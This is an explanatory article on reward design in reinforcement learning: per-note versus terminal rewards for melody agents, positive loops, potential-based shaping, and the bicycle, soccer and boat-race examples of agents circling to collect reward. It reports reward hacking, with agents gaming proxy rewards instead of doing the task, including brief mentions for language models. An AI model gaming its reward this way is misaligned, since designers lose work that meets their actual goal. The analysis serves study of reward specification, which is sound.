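# Per-note rewards, positive loops and terminal rewards in music and sequence generation

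## Composing music one note at a time as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play video games, control robots and write text. It also suits music, because an agent can build a melody one note at a time.

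Whoever trains such an agent can reward each note as soon as the agent writes it, or score the whole melody once it is finished. An agent rewarded for individual notes can often earn the same reward again by repeating them, and may end up filling the melody with those notes. A single score at the end can remove that incentive, but only if the score doesn't itself increase with every repeat, and the delay makes learning harder.

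### States, actions and policies

In C major, the nursery song "Frère Jacques" opens with the notes C D E C, C D E C. If an agent has written the first three notes, the *state* is the melody so far, C D E. The *action* is the choice of the next note, here C, which makes the new state C D E C. Two surveys, *Music Generation by Deep Learning* (2017) and *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (2017), set the problem up this way. According to *Automated composition of Galician Xota*, so does RL Tuner, a well-known system from Google's Magenta project.

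The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing notes, which gives each possible next note a probability in every state. After C D E, for example, it might give 50% to C, 30% to F and the rest to other notes. Training changes these probabilities. When the agent chooses a C, a C is always added to the melody, whereas a robot that chooses to step left may slip. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that the same is true of language models, which write text in small pieces called tokens. The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

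One complete run, from the first note to the last, is an *episode*, and the state in which it ends is the *terminal state*, which here is the complete eight-note melody. Some designers fix the length in advance, while others give the agent a "stop" action. Language models use such an action to end their answers, unless they reach a maximum length first.

### Adding up the rewards

Call the reward for the first note r₁, for the second r₂, and so on. The *return* of the episode is their sum, with later rewards counting for less:

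G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ⁷r₈

The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent must wait for it. Without discounting, the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). "Expected" means averaged over the melodies the policy might write, since the same policy can write a different one each time.

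With γ = 1, a reward at the eighth note counts as much as one at the first, so an agent can do well by writing a low-reward note that sets up a better one. With γ = 0, only the reward for the current note counts. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such an agent fully myopic. *RL-Duet* (2020) describes a system that improvises alongside a human player. It notes that if the reward is the probability of the note under a model of existing music, training with γ = 0 is equivalent to ordinary next-note prediction and doesn't account for the long-range shape of the piece.

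### Two ways to pay

Suppose the designer likes smooth melodies and awards one point whenever the melody moves to a neighbouring note of the scale, such as from C to D. The designer can give each point immediately, as a *per-step reward* (in music, a per-note reward), or wait until the terminal state and give the total, as a *terminal reward*. Work on language models usually calls a terminal reward an outcome reward.

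| Note | C | D | E | C | C | D | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-note reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Terminal reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With γ = 1, both rows add up to 4. With γ = 0.9, the per-note rewards are worth 2.83 at the start of the melody, while the terminal reward is worth 1.91 because the agent doesn't receive it until seven steps later.

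The rewards in both rows count smooth moves and differ only in when the agent receives the points. With γ = 1 and every melody eight notes long, each melody therefore has the same return under either scheme. An agent that alternated between C and D would earn the maximum of 7 under both, as would one that played a plain scale. Delaying the reward doesn't by itself change which melodies have the highest return, so to do that the designer has to change what the reward measures. Waiting until the end makes this easier, because a score for the whole melody can depend on things that no single note has, such as whether the second phrase echoes the first.

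If the agent decides when to stop, a discount factor below 1 favours short pieces. At γ = 0.9, a final reward of 10 is worth 4.78 at the first note of an eight-note melody and 2.06 at the first note of a sixteen-note one. Yang and colleagues describe this effect in language models, where nearly everyone avoids it by setting γ to 1.

### Why pay by the note, and why not

The main argument for per-note rewards is that the agent learns faster. At first it chooses notes more or less at random, and the seven notes of C major allow 7⁸, or 5,764,801, eight-note melodies. If a terminal reward is nonzero for only a handful of these, nearly every attempt gets zero, and the agent can't learn from zeros alone. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about mathematical reasoning, where the chance of finding a correct solution at random falls exponentially with the number of steps.

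The terminal reward is one number for eight decisions. If the melody gets 3 out of 10, the score doesn't show whether the problem was the second note, the seventh, or how the two sat together. Working this out is the problem of *credit assignment*, and *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists delayed and sparse rewards among its known difficulties. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem in language models, Zhang (2026) explains that some widely used methods don't try to solve it and instead give every token in an answer the same credit. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter sequences. Over a long task, one wrong move at the third turn causes dozens of correct later moves to receive the same penalty. Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, likewise attribute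 unstable and inefficient learning on long tasks to having only a final reward.

Eight notes is very short compared with the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, which Zhang puts at about 23,000 tokens on average for one set of competition problems. A full piece of music falls between the two, and the longer it is, the stronger the case for giving some reward before the end.

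A per-note reward usually scores a note before the agent has written the notes that follow, which can determine whether it fits. The fifth note of "Frère Jacques" is the second C in a row, so a rule against repeated notes would penalize it. Three notes later, it is clear that this C was right because it began the repeat of the opening phrase. If the agent had instead kept repeating C, the penalty would have been correct. At the fifth note, nobody can tell which will happen. A designer can delay scoring until the piece is finished. *RL-Duet* computes its rewards only after the whole improvisation, but it still assigns one to each note.

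Yang and colleagues argue that each extra reward a designer adds also gives the policy one more thing to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they leave fewer degrees of freedom. They do not measure this, and they acknowledge that sparse rewards have a weakness too, since a model rewarded only for the outcome can be right for the wrong reasons.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the reward as written while failing at what its designer wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer is after, from the proxy, which is the reward the agent actually trains on. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

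J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true one.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers its true reward from 2 to 1, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it is not hackable, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans raises one reward while lowering the other.

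Such safe omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may follow any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy cannot be hacked only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, there is always a less trivial exception. They concede that the definition is arguably too strict. A hackable proxy also won't necessarily be hacked, because training may never find the bad policy.

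*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, the behaviour the designer would otherwise have used. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy would have. In the paper's traffic example, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed block the on-ramps of a highway. Traffic on the highway flows freely, but the cars on the ramps stand still, and the true reward is lower than under ordinary human driving. For a melody agent, the natural base policy would be a model trained only to imitate existing tunes.

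Either definition is awkward to apply to music, since the true reward is presumably something like what listeners think of the piece, which nobody has a formula for. To show that a music agent has hacked its reward, someone has to listen to the music, or at least measure something the reward doesn't include. Neither definition depends on when the reward is given, so an agent can also hack a terminal reward, which is a proxy like any other.

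### Positive loops and ordinary repetition

A *positive loop* is a sequence of actions that an agent can repeat for a net gain in reward each time, and that yields more reward than doing the task. Knox and Stone, who studied agents that learn from the approval and disapproval of human trainers, call these "positive circuits". With γ = 1, an agent that can repeat the loop forever collects an infinite return, while finishing the task ends the reward. The optimal policy therefore never finishes, however large the reward for finishing. Discounting makes the return finite but may not solve the problem. At γ = 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 reward per step still has a return of about 50.

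Knox and Stone saw this happen in an experiment where the task was to drive a simulated car to the top of a hill, with rewards from models of 19 trainers' feedback. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and the five agents whose behaviour they inspected were going round in circuits. The trainers had taught agents with γ = 0, which might have skewed the result, but performance also fell as γ rose in a second experiment, where people taught agents at the same γ used in the test.

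Unlike the car on the hillside, an agent composing a melody never, strictly speaking, returns to an earlier state, because each note makes the melody longer. C D C D is a different state from C D. But the part of the state that determines the reward can repeat. If the reward depends only on the last two notes, the agent faces the same rewards after C D C D as after C D, and the loop works as well as it does on the hillside until the melody ends.

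Per-step rewards can also reward one achievement repeatedly without any loop. Suppose an agent writing an eight-note melody gets a point after every note as long as the melody contains a G. An agent that writes its first G as the second note gets seven points, while one that waits until the last note gets one. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared a cumulative reward of this sort with one given only for changes in progress, using agents that work through visual tasks step by step. The agents rewarded for changes fully completed 3.2 percentage points more of the tasks. This modest gap suggests that repeatedly rewarding the same achievement can do some harm without preventing the agent from learning.

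Repetition can also improve a melody. Every phrase of "Frère Jacques" comes twice, and the song would be worse without the repeats. *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* lists "avoidance of excessive repetitions" among the constraints a designer might add to a melody agent, which leaves open how much is excessive. *RL-Musician* (Lysenko, 2020) makes the rule exact for a program that writes short two-part phrases. The program receives a penalty for every fragment of at least half a bar that is immediately repeated. Under that rule, "Frère Jacques", treated as a single line, would receive a penalty when its second bar repeats the first. Lysenko acknowledges that longer pieces bring in motifs, short ideas that a composer deliberately brings back, and that the program leaves out this kind of long-term structure.

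In a positive loop, the agent repeats itself because each repeat brings another reward, and it would continue for as long as there were notes to write. The same eight notes could also come from an agent with a good sense of how nursery songs go, so the notes alone don't always show whether there was a loop. To tell, one has to know what the reward measured, whether the agent received it at every step or only at the end, and whether the length was fixed, since an agent that can delay the ending can keep collecting reward. These three facts, together with what the agent did, make it possible to compare a melody writer with a robot or a language model.

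## A toy melody agent that earns most by repeating two notes

A toy agent writes melodies using only three notes, C, E and G. Its designer likes the leap between C and G, so the agent earns 3 points each time the melody moves from C to G or from G to C. Each of the seven other possible moves, including repeats such as C to C, earns 1 point. The first note earns nothing, since no move leads to it.

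A melody of 16 notes has 15 moves, so it can score at most 15 × 3 = 45. The agent could write 43,046,721 such melodies, and only two of them reach 45: C G C G and so on to the end, and the same thing starting on G. Compare a melody that uses everything the agent has:

C C E E G G C G E C G C G C G C

Its first nine moves use each of the nine possible moves once and earn 2 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 13 points. The last six alternate between C and G and earn 18, for a total of 31. The designer presumably wanted the leap to be common in a melody that also included other moves, but the rule doesn't capture that, because the fifteenth leap earns as much as the first.

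Averaging the rewards doesn't help, because every melody has 15 moves and dividing by 15 can't change their order. The alternating melody averages 3 per move and the varied one about 2.07. Murphy describes the average reward as the usual replacement for the sum in tasks that never end. The loop has the highest average there too, because no move earns more than 3.

Lowering the discount factor γ, which gives future rewards less weight, doesn't help the toy agent either, although Knox and Stone's agents did worse at a higher γ. The note with the highest reward after C is G, and after G it is C, so even an agent with γ = 0 alternates between them once it has written either one.

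### Why long melodies settle into a cycle

The exact scores matter less than the fact that each depends on only two notes. More generally, the score for a new note could depend on the last k notes, including the new one. We can represent this as a graph with a point for every possible run of k − 1 notes and an arrow for each note that could come next. In the toy, k is 2, so there are three points (C, E and G) and nine arrows, each labelled with its score. A melody is then a walk along the arrows, and with γ = 1 the return is the sum of their labels. *Computable Ergodic Optimisation* (Gayral and Hoyrup, 2026) uses a graph of this kind, called a De Bruijn graph, to study infinite sequences of symbols. With twelve notes and k = 4, the graph would have 1,728 points, but a long enough walk must still return to a point it has already visited.

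This makes it possible to cut any melody into cycles. Follow the walk until it returns to an earlier point, cut out the stretch between the two visits, join the ends and carry on. The varied melody comes apart like this:

| Cycle | Moves | Points scored | Mean per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| C C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G G | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C E G C | 3 | 5 | 1.67 |
| C G E C | 3 | 5 | 1.67 |
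| C G C, three times | 6 | 18 | 3 |

This melody starts and ends on C, so nothing is left over. In general, a path remains that visits each point at most once. In a graph with N points, this path has at most N − 1 moves, however long the melody was.

The mean score across all the cycles is an average of their means, weighted by length, so it can't exceed the mean of the best cycle. In *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning*, Tranos and Proutiere (2021) use this decomposition into cycles to prove that when the result of every action is certain, some simple cycle achieves the best possible long-run average. A simple cycle visits no point twice before returning to its start.

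Write μ for the highest mean of any cycle, M for the highest score of any single move and n for the number of moves. The cycles contribute at most μ per move and the leftover path at most M per move, so

total score ≤ μn + (N − 1)(M − μ)

The second term doesn't grow with n. An agent that goes straight to the best cycle and stays there also scores μn, give or take a constant, so no other melody can beat it by more than a fixed number of points. (*Runtime Consultants* (2025) applies the same strategy to advising a running system: from wherever it is, take the shortest path to the reachable cycle with the highest mean.)

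Let ν be the mean of the next-best cycle. Every move on a cycle other than the best one loses at least μ − ν. An optimal melody can lose only a constant amount in this way, so the number of such moves has a limit that doesn't depend on the melody's length. In an optimal melody of a million notes, nearly all the notes belong to the best cycle, or to several cycles if they tie for best. In the toy, ν is 5/3, so the nine moves that the varied melody makes off the best cycle must lose at least 12 points, and they lose 14.

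One can find the best cycle without listing them all. Karp (1978) gave a method whose running time grows only with the number of points times the number of arrows. It looks for the lowest mean, and reversing the signs gives the highest. Choose a starting point, and let H_j(v) be the highest score of any walk of exactly j moves from there to v. Then

μ = max over v of [ min over j < N of (H_N(v) − H_j(v)) / (N − j) ]

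Starting from C, the toy gives these values of H:

| Moves | Ending on C | Ending on E | Ending on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

For C, the three quotients are 7/3, 3 and 1, so the smallest is 1. For E, both available quotients are 3. For G, they are 3 and 5, so the smallest is 3. The largest of these minima is 3, which equals the mean of the C–G loop.

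Karp also gave a recipe for recovering the cycle, but according to Gayral and Hoyrup, nobody noticed for four decades that his argument was incorrect. The recipe is to take a v and j that yield μ and find a cycle of N − j moves inside the best N-move walk to v. This can fail even with three notes. With v = E and j = 2, it requires a one-move cycle in C G C E, which has none.

Gayral and Hoyrup's algorithm identifies every pattern that can occur on a best cycle and forbids the rest. For the toy agent, it would keep the two leaps and forbid the other seven moves. One of their examples shows that a small change in one reward can change the entire piece. In musical terms, there are two notes, and changing from one to the other earns −1. Repeating the low note earns 0 and repeating the high note earns λ. The best endless melody repeats the high note if λ is slightly above 0 and the low note if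 λ is slightly below 0.

A longer window allows longer cycles, so the agent might end up repeating a whole phrase. That would sound better than two notes, but it is still a loop. Even when the score depends on the entire sequence, Gayral and Hoyrup cite results showing that the best sequences are still periodic in the typical case if the influence of distant symbols shrinks quickly enough. If that influence can fade arbitrarily slowly, the best sequences in the typical case contain every possible pattern.

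### When the agent chooses the length

So far every melody has had 16 notes. Suppose instead that the agent can stop whenever it likes, that stopping earns B points, and that each further note earns r. Stopping now is worth B. Playing on for ever is worth

r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

Playing forever therefore returns more than stopping when r is greater than (1 − γ)B. With γ = 0.9 and B = 20, the threshold is 2 points per note. The C–G loop earns 3 points per note, for a discounted return of 30, so the agent keeps looping rather than stopping for 20. Playing n more notes and then stopping also returns less than 30, because the return is a weighted average of 30 and 20, with weights 1 − γⁿ and γⁿ.

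The 20-point bonus does work on other melodies. An endless series of 1-point moves is worth only 10 points, and repeating all nine moves in any order is worth at most 16.2. A designer who tested the bonus on melodies like these would conclude that it is plenty to make the agent finish, but it fails on the two-note loop, which is the melody the agent will find.

Murphy interprets the discount factor γ as assuming that the interaction has a 1 − γ probability of ending at each step. Under that interpretation, γ = 0.9 gives an expected length of about ten more notes, so the loop, at 3 points per note, is worth 30. At γ = 0.99 the expected length is about a hundred notes, the loop is worth 300, and the threshold for playing on falls to 0.2. The designer could raise the bonus B, but if it exceeds the value of the loop and doesn't depend on the quality of the piece, the agent earns most by stopping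 at once.

Without discounting, whether the optimal policy ends depends only on the sign of the loop's total reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examined rewards that a program infers from preferences between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. A loop with a positive total keeps the optimal policy going forever, as it did with the simulated car, but if every loop has a negative total, the optimal policy ends because continuing would reduce its total reward without limit. They used the sign of the best loop to predict which of two ways of using the learned rewards would perform better in small grid worlds. The two methods differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of those.

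Preferences between equally long sequences don't determine whether rewards are positive or negative, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves those comparisons unchanged. The constant a program learns is therefore arbitrary. In the toy example, subtracting 2 from the reward for every move leaves the C–G loop as the only cycle with a positive total. Subtracting 4 makes every reward negative, so the agent favors the shortest melody allowed. If all melodies have 16 notes, neither subtraction changes their ranking. Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers so often fix the length of an episode.

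Another idea is to use both positive and negative rewards. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an agent that learns by copying an expert. The agent gains R for an action the expert would take and loses R for any other, so it loses what it gained when it goes round a loop. This assumes that the expert doesn't loop, which is a poor assumption for music because the composers an agent would copy often repeat themselves.

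An agent also has an incentive to put off the ending when it earns a reward at every step for all the progress it has made so far. Chen and colleagues give a case in which this cumulative reward favours an agent that holds on to partial results and never answers over one that works steadily to the end. The gap between the two agents' rewards grows in proportion to the number of steps allowed. In the same case, rewarding changes in progress ranks the agents correctly at any length.

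### Moving the reward to the end

If the agent receives a reward only when it stops, an endless piece earns nothing. Any finished piece with a positive score earns more, so the agent no longer benefits from playing forever.

The agent may still have a reason to loop. If the designer returns to 16 notes, adds up the same 15 scores and awards the total with the last note, the alternating melody still gets 45 and the varied one 31. Discounting at γ = 0.9 multiplies both totals by 0.9¹⁵, giving 9.27 and 6.38, so the loop still earns more.

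If the agent also chooses the length and γ = 1, one more leap before stopping always adds 3 points to the terminal sum, so a longer melody can always score higher. With γ = 0.9, a melody of n leaps is worth 3n × 0.9ⁿ, which peaks at about 10.46 for nine or ten leaps. The terminal reward then limits the loop to ten or eleven notes, but the agent still alternates between C and G for the whole melody.

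### Changing what the reward measures

Now suppose that each distinct move counts only once. The alternating melody contains two distinct moves and scores 6. The varied melody contains all nine and scores 13. This reverses the order, and it does so under either schedule of payment, since the designer can award the points for a move the first time it occurs and nothing after that. With γ = 1 the returns are:

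| What the reward measures | When the agent receives it | Alternating melody | Varied melody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move | Each note | 45 | 31 |
| Every move | The end | 45 | 31 |
| Each distinct move once | Each note | 6 | 13 |
| Each distinct move once | The end | 6 | 13 |

The argument about cycles no longer leads to a loop, because the score for the next move depends on everything the agent has written. Adding a record of the moves used so far to each point would restore the graph, with 3 × 2⁹ = 1,536 points. The record can only grow, so the agent can return to the same point only by using no new moves, which earns nothing. Every cycle in the larger graph therefore has a mean reward of 0. Potential-based shaping protects against loops in a related way, by rewarding only the change in a score attached to states.

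A penalty on short patterns is a weaker remedy. RL Tuner, for example, penalizes repetition. In the toy, a penalty for playing the same note twice in a row would have no effect on C G C G, because its notes always change. If the designer instead deducts a point whenever the last four notes have the form x y x y, alternation earns only 2 points per move in the long run. But the agent can switch to C G C C G C C G C, which avoids the pattern and earns 7 points every three moves. Because the penalty still depends on a short window of notes, some repeating cycle will still earn the most.

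The agent also needs a memory. Murphy notes that a common shortcut, treating the last few observations as the state, can't capture long-range dependencies. If the toy agent's policy always makes the same choice after the same note, it must end up in a cycle, as Tranos and Proutiere point out for fixed rules of this kind. With three notes, it can use at most three distinct moves, as in E C G C G C, and scores at most 7 of the possible 13 points.

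Counting each distinct move only once also limits the damage from a badly chosen point value. Suppose the leaps were no better than the other moves, and the designer overrated them by 2 points each. This mistake adds 30 points to the alternating melody's score when every move counts, but only 4 when each distinct move counts once. Chen and colleagues show the same effect for errors in an automatic checker. If its measure of progress can be wrong by up to ε at each step, a cumulative reward can be off by Tε after T steps, while a reward for changes in progress can be off by at most 2ε.

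The new measure is not a good description of music, though. Once the agent has used all nine moves, it can earn nothing more and can fill the remaining notes with C. At least 157,464 of the 16-note melodies get the same score, 13, including one that ends with seven Cs in a row. The measure would also give "Frère Jacques" no points for the moves inside its second phrase, because they all occurred in the first.

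### Why discounting favours short pieces

Suppose the score still counts each distinct move once, but the agent receives it only with the last note and can stop at any point up to 16 notes. At γ = 0.9, the three-note melody C G C scores 6 points, which are worth 6 × 0.9² = 4.86 to the agent at the start. The varied 16-note melody scores 13 points, more than twice as many, but they are worth 13 × 0.9¹⁵, or about 2.68, at the start, which is little more than half as much.

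This is partly because the last six notes earn nothing and delay the reward. If the agent stops after ten notes, as soon as it has used all nine moves, the melody is worth 5.04, slightly more than the stub. At γ = 0.9, the best melody is even shorter, with six or seven notes, and is worth about 5.31. It leaves out three or four of the nine moves. After the two leaps, each new move raises the score from s to s + 1 but multiplies the whole reward by γ once more, so adding it is worthwhile only when γ(s + 1) is greater than s. The last move takes the score from 12 to 13, so it is worth including only if γ is above 12/13, or about 0.923. Above that value, the ten-note melody is best, and discounting only discourages the agent from adding notes that earn nothing.

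Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind for tasks with a final answer that is either right or wrong. If there are finitely many policies and γ is close enough to 1, the optimal policy has the highest possible chance of success and, among policies with that chance, reaches a right answer in the fewest steps on average. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the task. In their example, a policy that always succeeds in three or four steps is optimal when γ is near 1, but if γ is too low, the optimal policy is one that takes two steps and sometimes fails.

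Ayoub and colleagues applied this by discounting the reward for correct answers when training language models. On several sets of mathematics problems, the answers became substantially shorter with no loss of accuracy. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that when the discount factor γ for the correctness reward was too low, a model quickly gave up on approaches that didn't seem to lead to an answer immediately. A low γ worked well for a repetition penalty, however, because it concentrated the penalty on the tokens responsible, and the researchers gave each kind of reward its own discount factor.

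In the toy example, the designer can avoid the bias towards short pieces by going back to per-note rewards. If the agent receives the points for each distinct move when it first makes that move, later notes can't reduce the value of points it already has. At γ = 0.9, the stub is then worth 5.13 and the varied 16-note melody is worth 7.53.

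## A bicycle, a soccer robot and a boat race that rewarded going in circles

The toy melody agent alternates between C and G because every leap earns as much as the one before. Three well-known agents outside music learned similar loops, one riding a bicycle, one playing soccer and one racing a boat. In each case the designers rewarded something that normally helps with the task, and the agent collected that reward without doing the task. A theorem from 1999 explains the bicycle and soccer failures and shows which extra rewards a designer can add safely.

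### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the goal was 1,000 metres from the start, and the agent used one neural network for balancing and another for steering. An untrained agent that keeps falling over will rarely reach the goal, so a reward for arriving would teach it very little. *Reward shaping* adds per-step rewards to speed up learning, and here the agent was also rewarded for riding towards the goal.

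In the first experiments, the agent received no penalty for riding away from the goal, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes the researchers' admission that their reward function favoured this behaviour.

Suppose the extra reward was proportional to the metres gained toward the goal. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap and loses those 60 metres during the other half. If losses aren't penalized, 17 laps earn slightly more than riding the whole kilometre to the goal, and further laps add more.

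*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such failures, changes the story by having the bicycle circle the goal, which would mean that it had got there. According to the list, the loop was also physically stable, so an agent that had only just learned to balance had another incentive to keep circling.

One fix is to penalize the agent for riding away from the goal, and another is to remove the extra reward. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* reports that about twenty years later, Le and colleagues used newer algorithms to train a single agent that steered to the goal without any reward shaping.

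### The soccer robot

A beginner also rarely scores goals, and a player has to reach the ball before it can score, so someone gave a soccer agent an extra reward for touching the ball. The agent learned to get to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as often as possible. *Specification Gaming Examples* credits the story to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that contains the theorem. Parr (2024) explains in the lecture slides *Shaping* that the total reward for touches outweighed the reward for scoring, and that the two are hard to balance.

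In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller describe one way to set that balance. They evolved a team of simulated players for the RoboCup-98 competition, using a method that breeds programs and keeps the better ones. Since random teams almost never score, they also gave credit for getting near the ball, kicking it and keeping it in the opponents' half. They scaled the scores so that each counted for more than all the less important ones combined. Kicking could earn at most a hundredth of a point in total, while each goal earned a full point, up to ten. A kick also counted only if the ball rolled out of kicking range, so a player that vibrated against the ball would have earned little.

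The caps matter as much as the scaling. If each touch earned a hundredth of a point with no limit, more than a hundred touches would earn more than a goal. A cap on the total keeps touches from making up for a failure to score.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

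The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Even so, it scored higher than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20% higher than human players.

OpenAI suggested several remedies but did not report testing them on the boat. The agent could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could also give feedback on its behaviour, and OpenAI thought even a very small amount might have prevented the circling. Or the agent could learn from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish, although OpenAI warned that it might learn the wrong lesson.

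As with the toy melody, awarding the same total at the end would still have rewarded circling, because the score counts every hit.

### Charging for retreat

Klassen illustrates the bicycle's problem with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. The agent loses 1 point for each move between neighbouring positions and earns 100 for the move from the fourth position to the goal. There is no discounting. To help the agent learn, the designer adds 3 points for each move from one position to the next towards the goal.

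A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still costs 1. Moving forward and back therefore earns 1 point and leaves the bicycle where it was. If the designer also deducts 3 points for each backward move, that move costs 4, and the round trip loses 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. Starting from the first position, the totals are:

| Route | No extra reward | Progress earns 3 | Progress earns 3, retreat costs 3 |
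|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step forward and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten such detours, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

When only progress earns points, an agent that takes more detours gets a higher total, and one that never finishes can collect points without limit. In the last column, the extra reward adds 9 points to every total, so the order of the routes doesn't change.

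With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, moving back and forth forever is worth less than going straight to the goal, but with γ = 0.999 it is worth more.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of repair works in general. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. In Klassen's example the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the original reward plus

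F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. According to the theorem, any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

To see why, take an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up the discounted extra rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. The same happens to the potential of every state between the first and the last, which leaves

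total extra reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Mathematicians call a sum that collapses like this a telescoping sum. The agent has no control over Φ(s₀), because it is fixed before the first action. If every terminal state has a potential of 0, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) is 0, and all episodes from the same start receive the same extra amount, −Φ(s₀). In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches 0 as T grows. Either way, shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves their ranking.

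If the agent goes round a cycle of L steps and returns to s₀, the cycle adds (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀). This is 0 when γ = 1 and slightly positive with discounting and a negative potential. But an agent that repeats the cycle forever collects only −Φ(s₀) in total, the same as an agent that finishes in a state with a potential of 0, so looping can bring forward some of that amount but can't increase it.

Parr notes that people who use shaping sometimes leave out the factor γ in the formula. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent steps from a state with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 3, then back. Without the factor, the agent gains 3 and loses 3 one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 2.7, so the round trip gains 0.3. With the factor, the initial gain is also 2.7, so the round trip gains nothing.

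A designer could give a potential of 1 to states where the soccer robot is touching the ball and 0 to all others. Reaching the ball would then bring an immediate reward of γ, and losing contact would bring a penalty of 1, so the robot would gain nothing by vibrating.

DeepMind (2020) describes the boat race's points for targets as shaping that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. That fits if the original reward was for finishing the race. In OpenAI's experiment, however, the score was the original reward, and potential-based shaping preserves whichever policies are optimal under that reward. Adding a potential for progress around the course would therefore have left circling in the lagoon just as attractive. OpenAI would first have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing, and could then have added the potential to help the agent learn to finish.

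### In what sense no other form will do

Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without the potential-based form may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. The exceptions are harmless changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

The condition comes from considering cycles. Suppose γ = 1 and the agent can get from any state to any other. If the extra rewards around some cycle add up to more than 0, then in some task the agent earns more by going round it than by doing what the designer wanted. If they add up to less than 0, then in some task the agent should go round the cycle but the extra rewards discourage it. Extra rewards that are safe in every task must therefore add up to 0 around every cycle.

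Any such reward comes from a potential. We can define the potential Φ(s) as the total extra reward along any path from a fixed starting state to s. Every path to s gives the same total, because adding the same return journey to any two of them makes two cycles, and the extra reward around each cycle adds up to 0. The extra reward for any single move is then the difference between the potentials at its two ends.

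A designer may have more freedom to change the reward when there is only one task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. For example, an extra point for every note is harmless when all melodies have the same length, but it can change the optimal policy when the agent chooses when to stop.

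### A melody never returns to the same state

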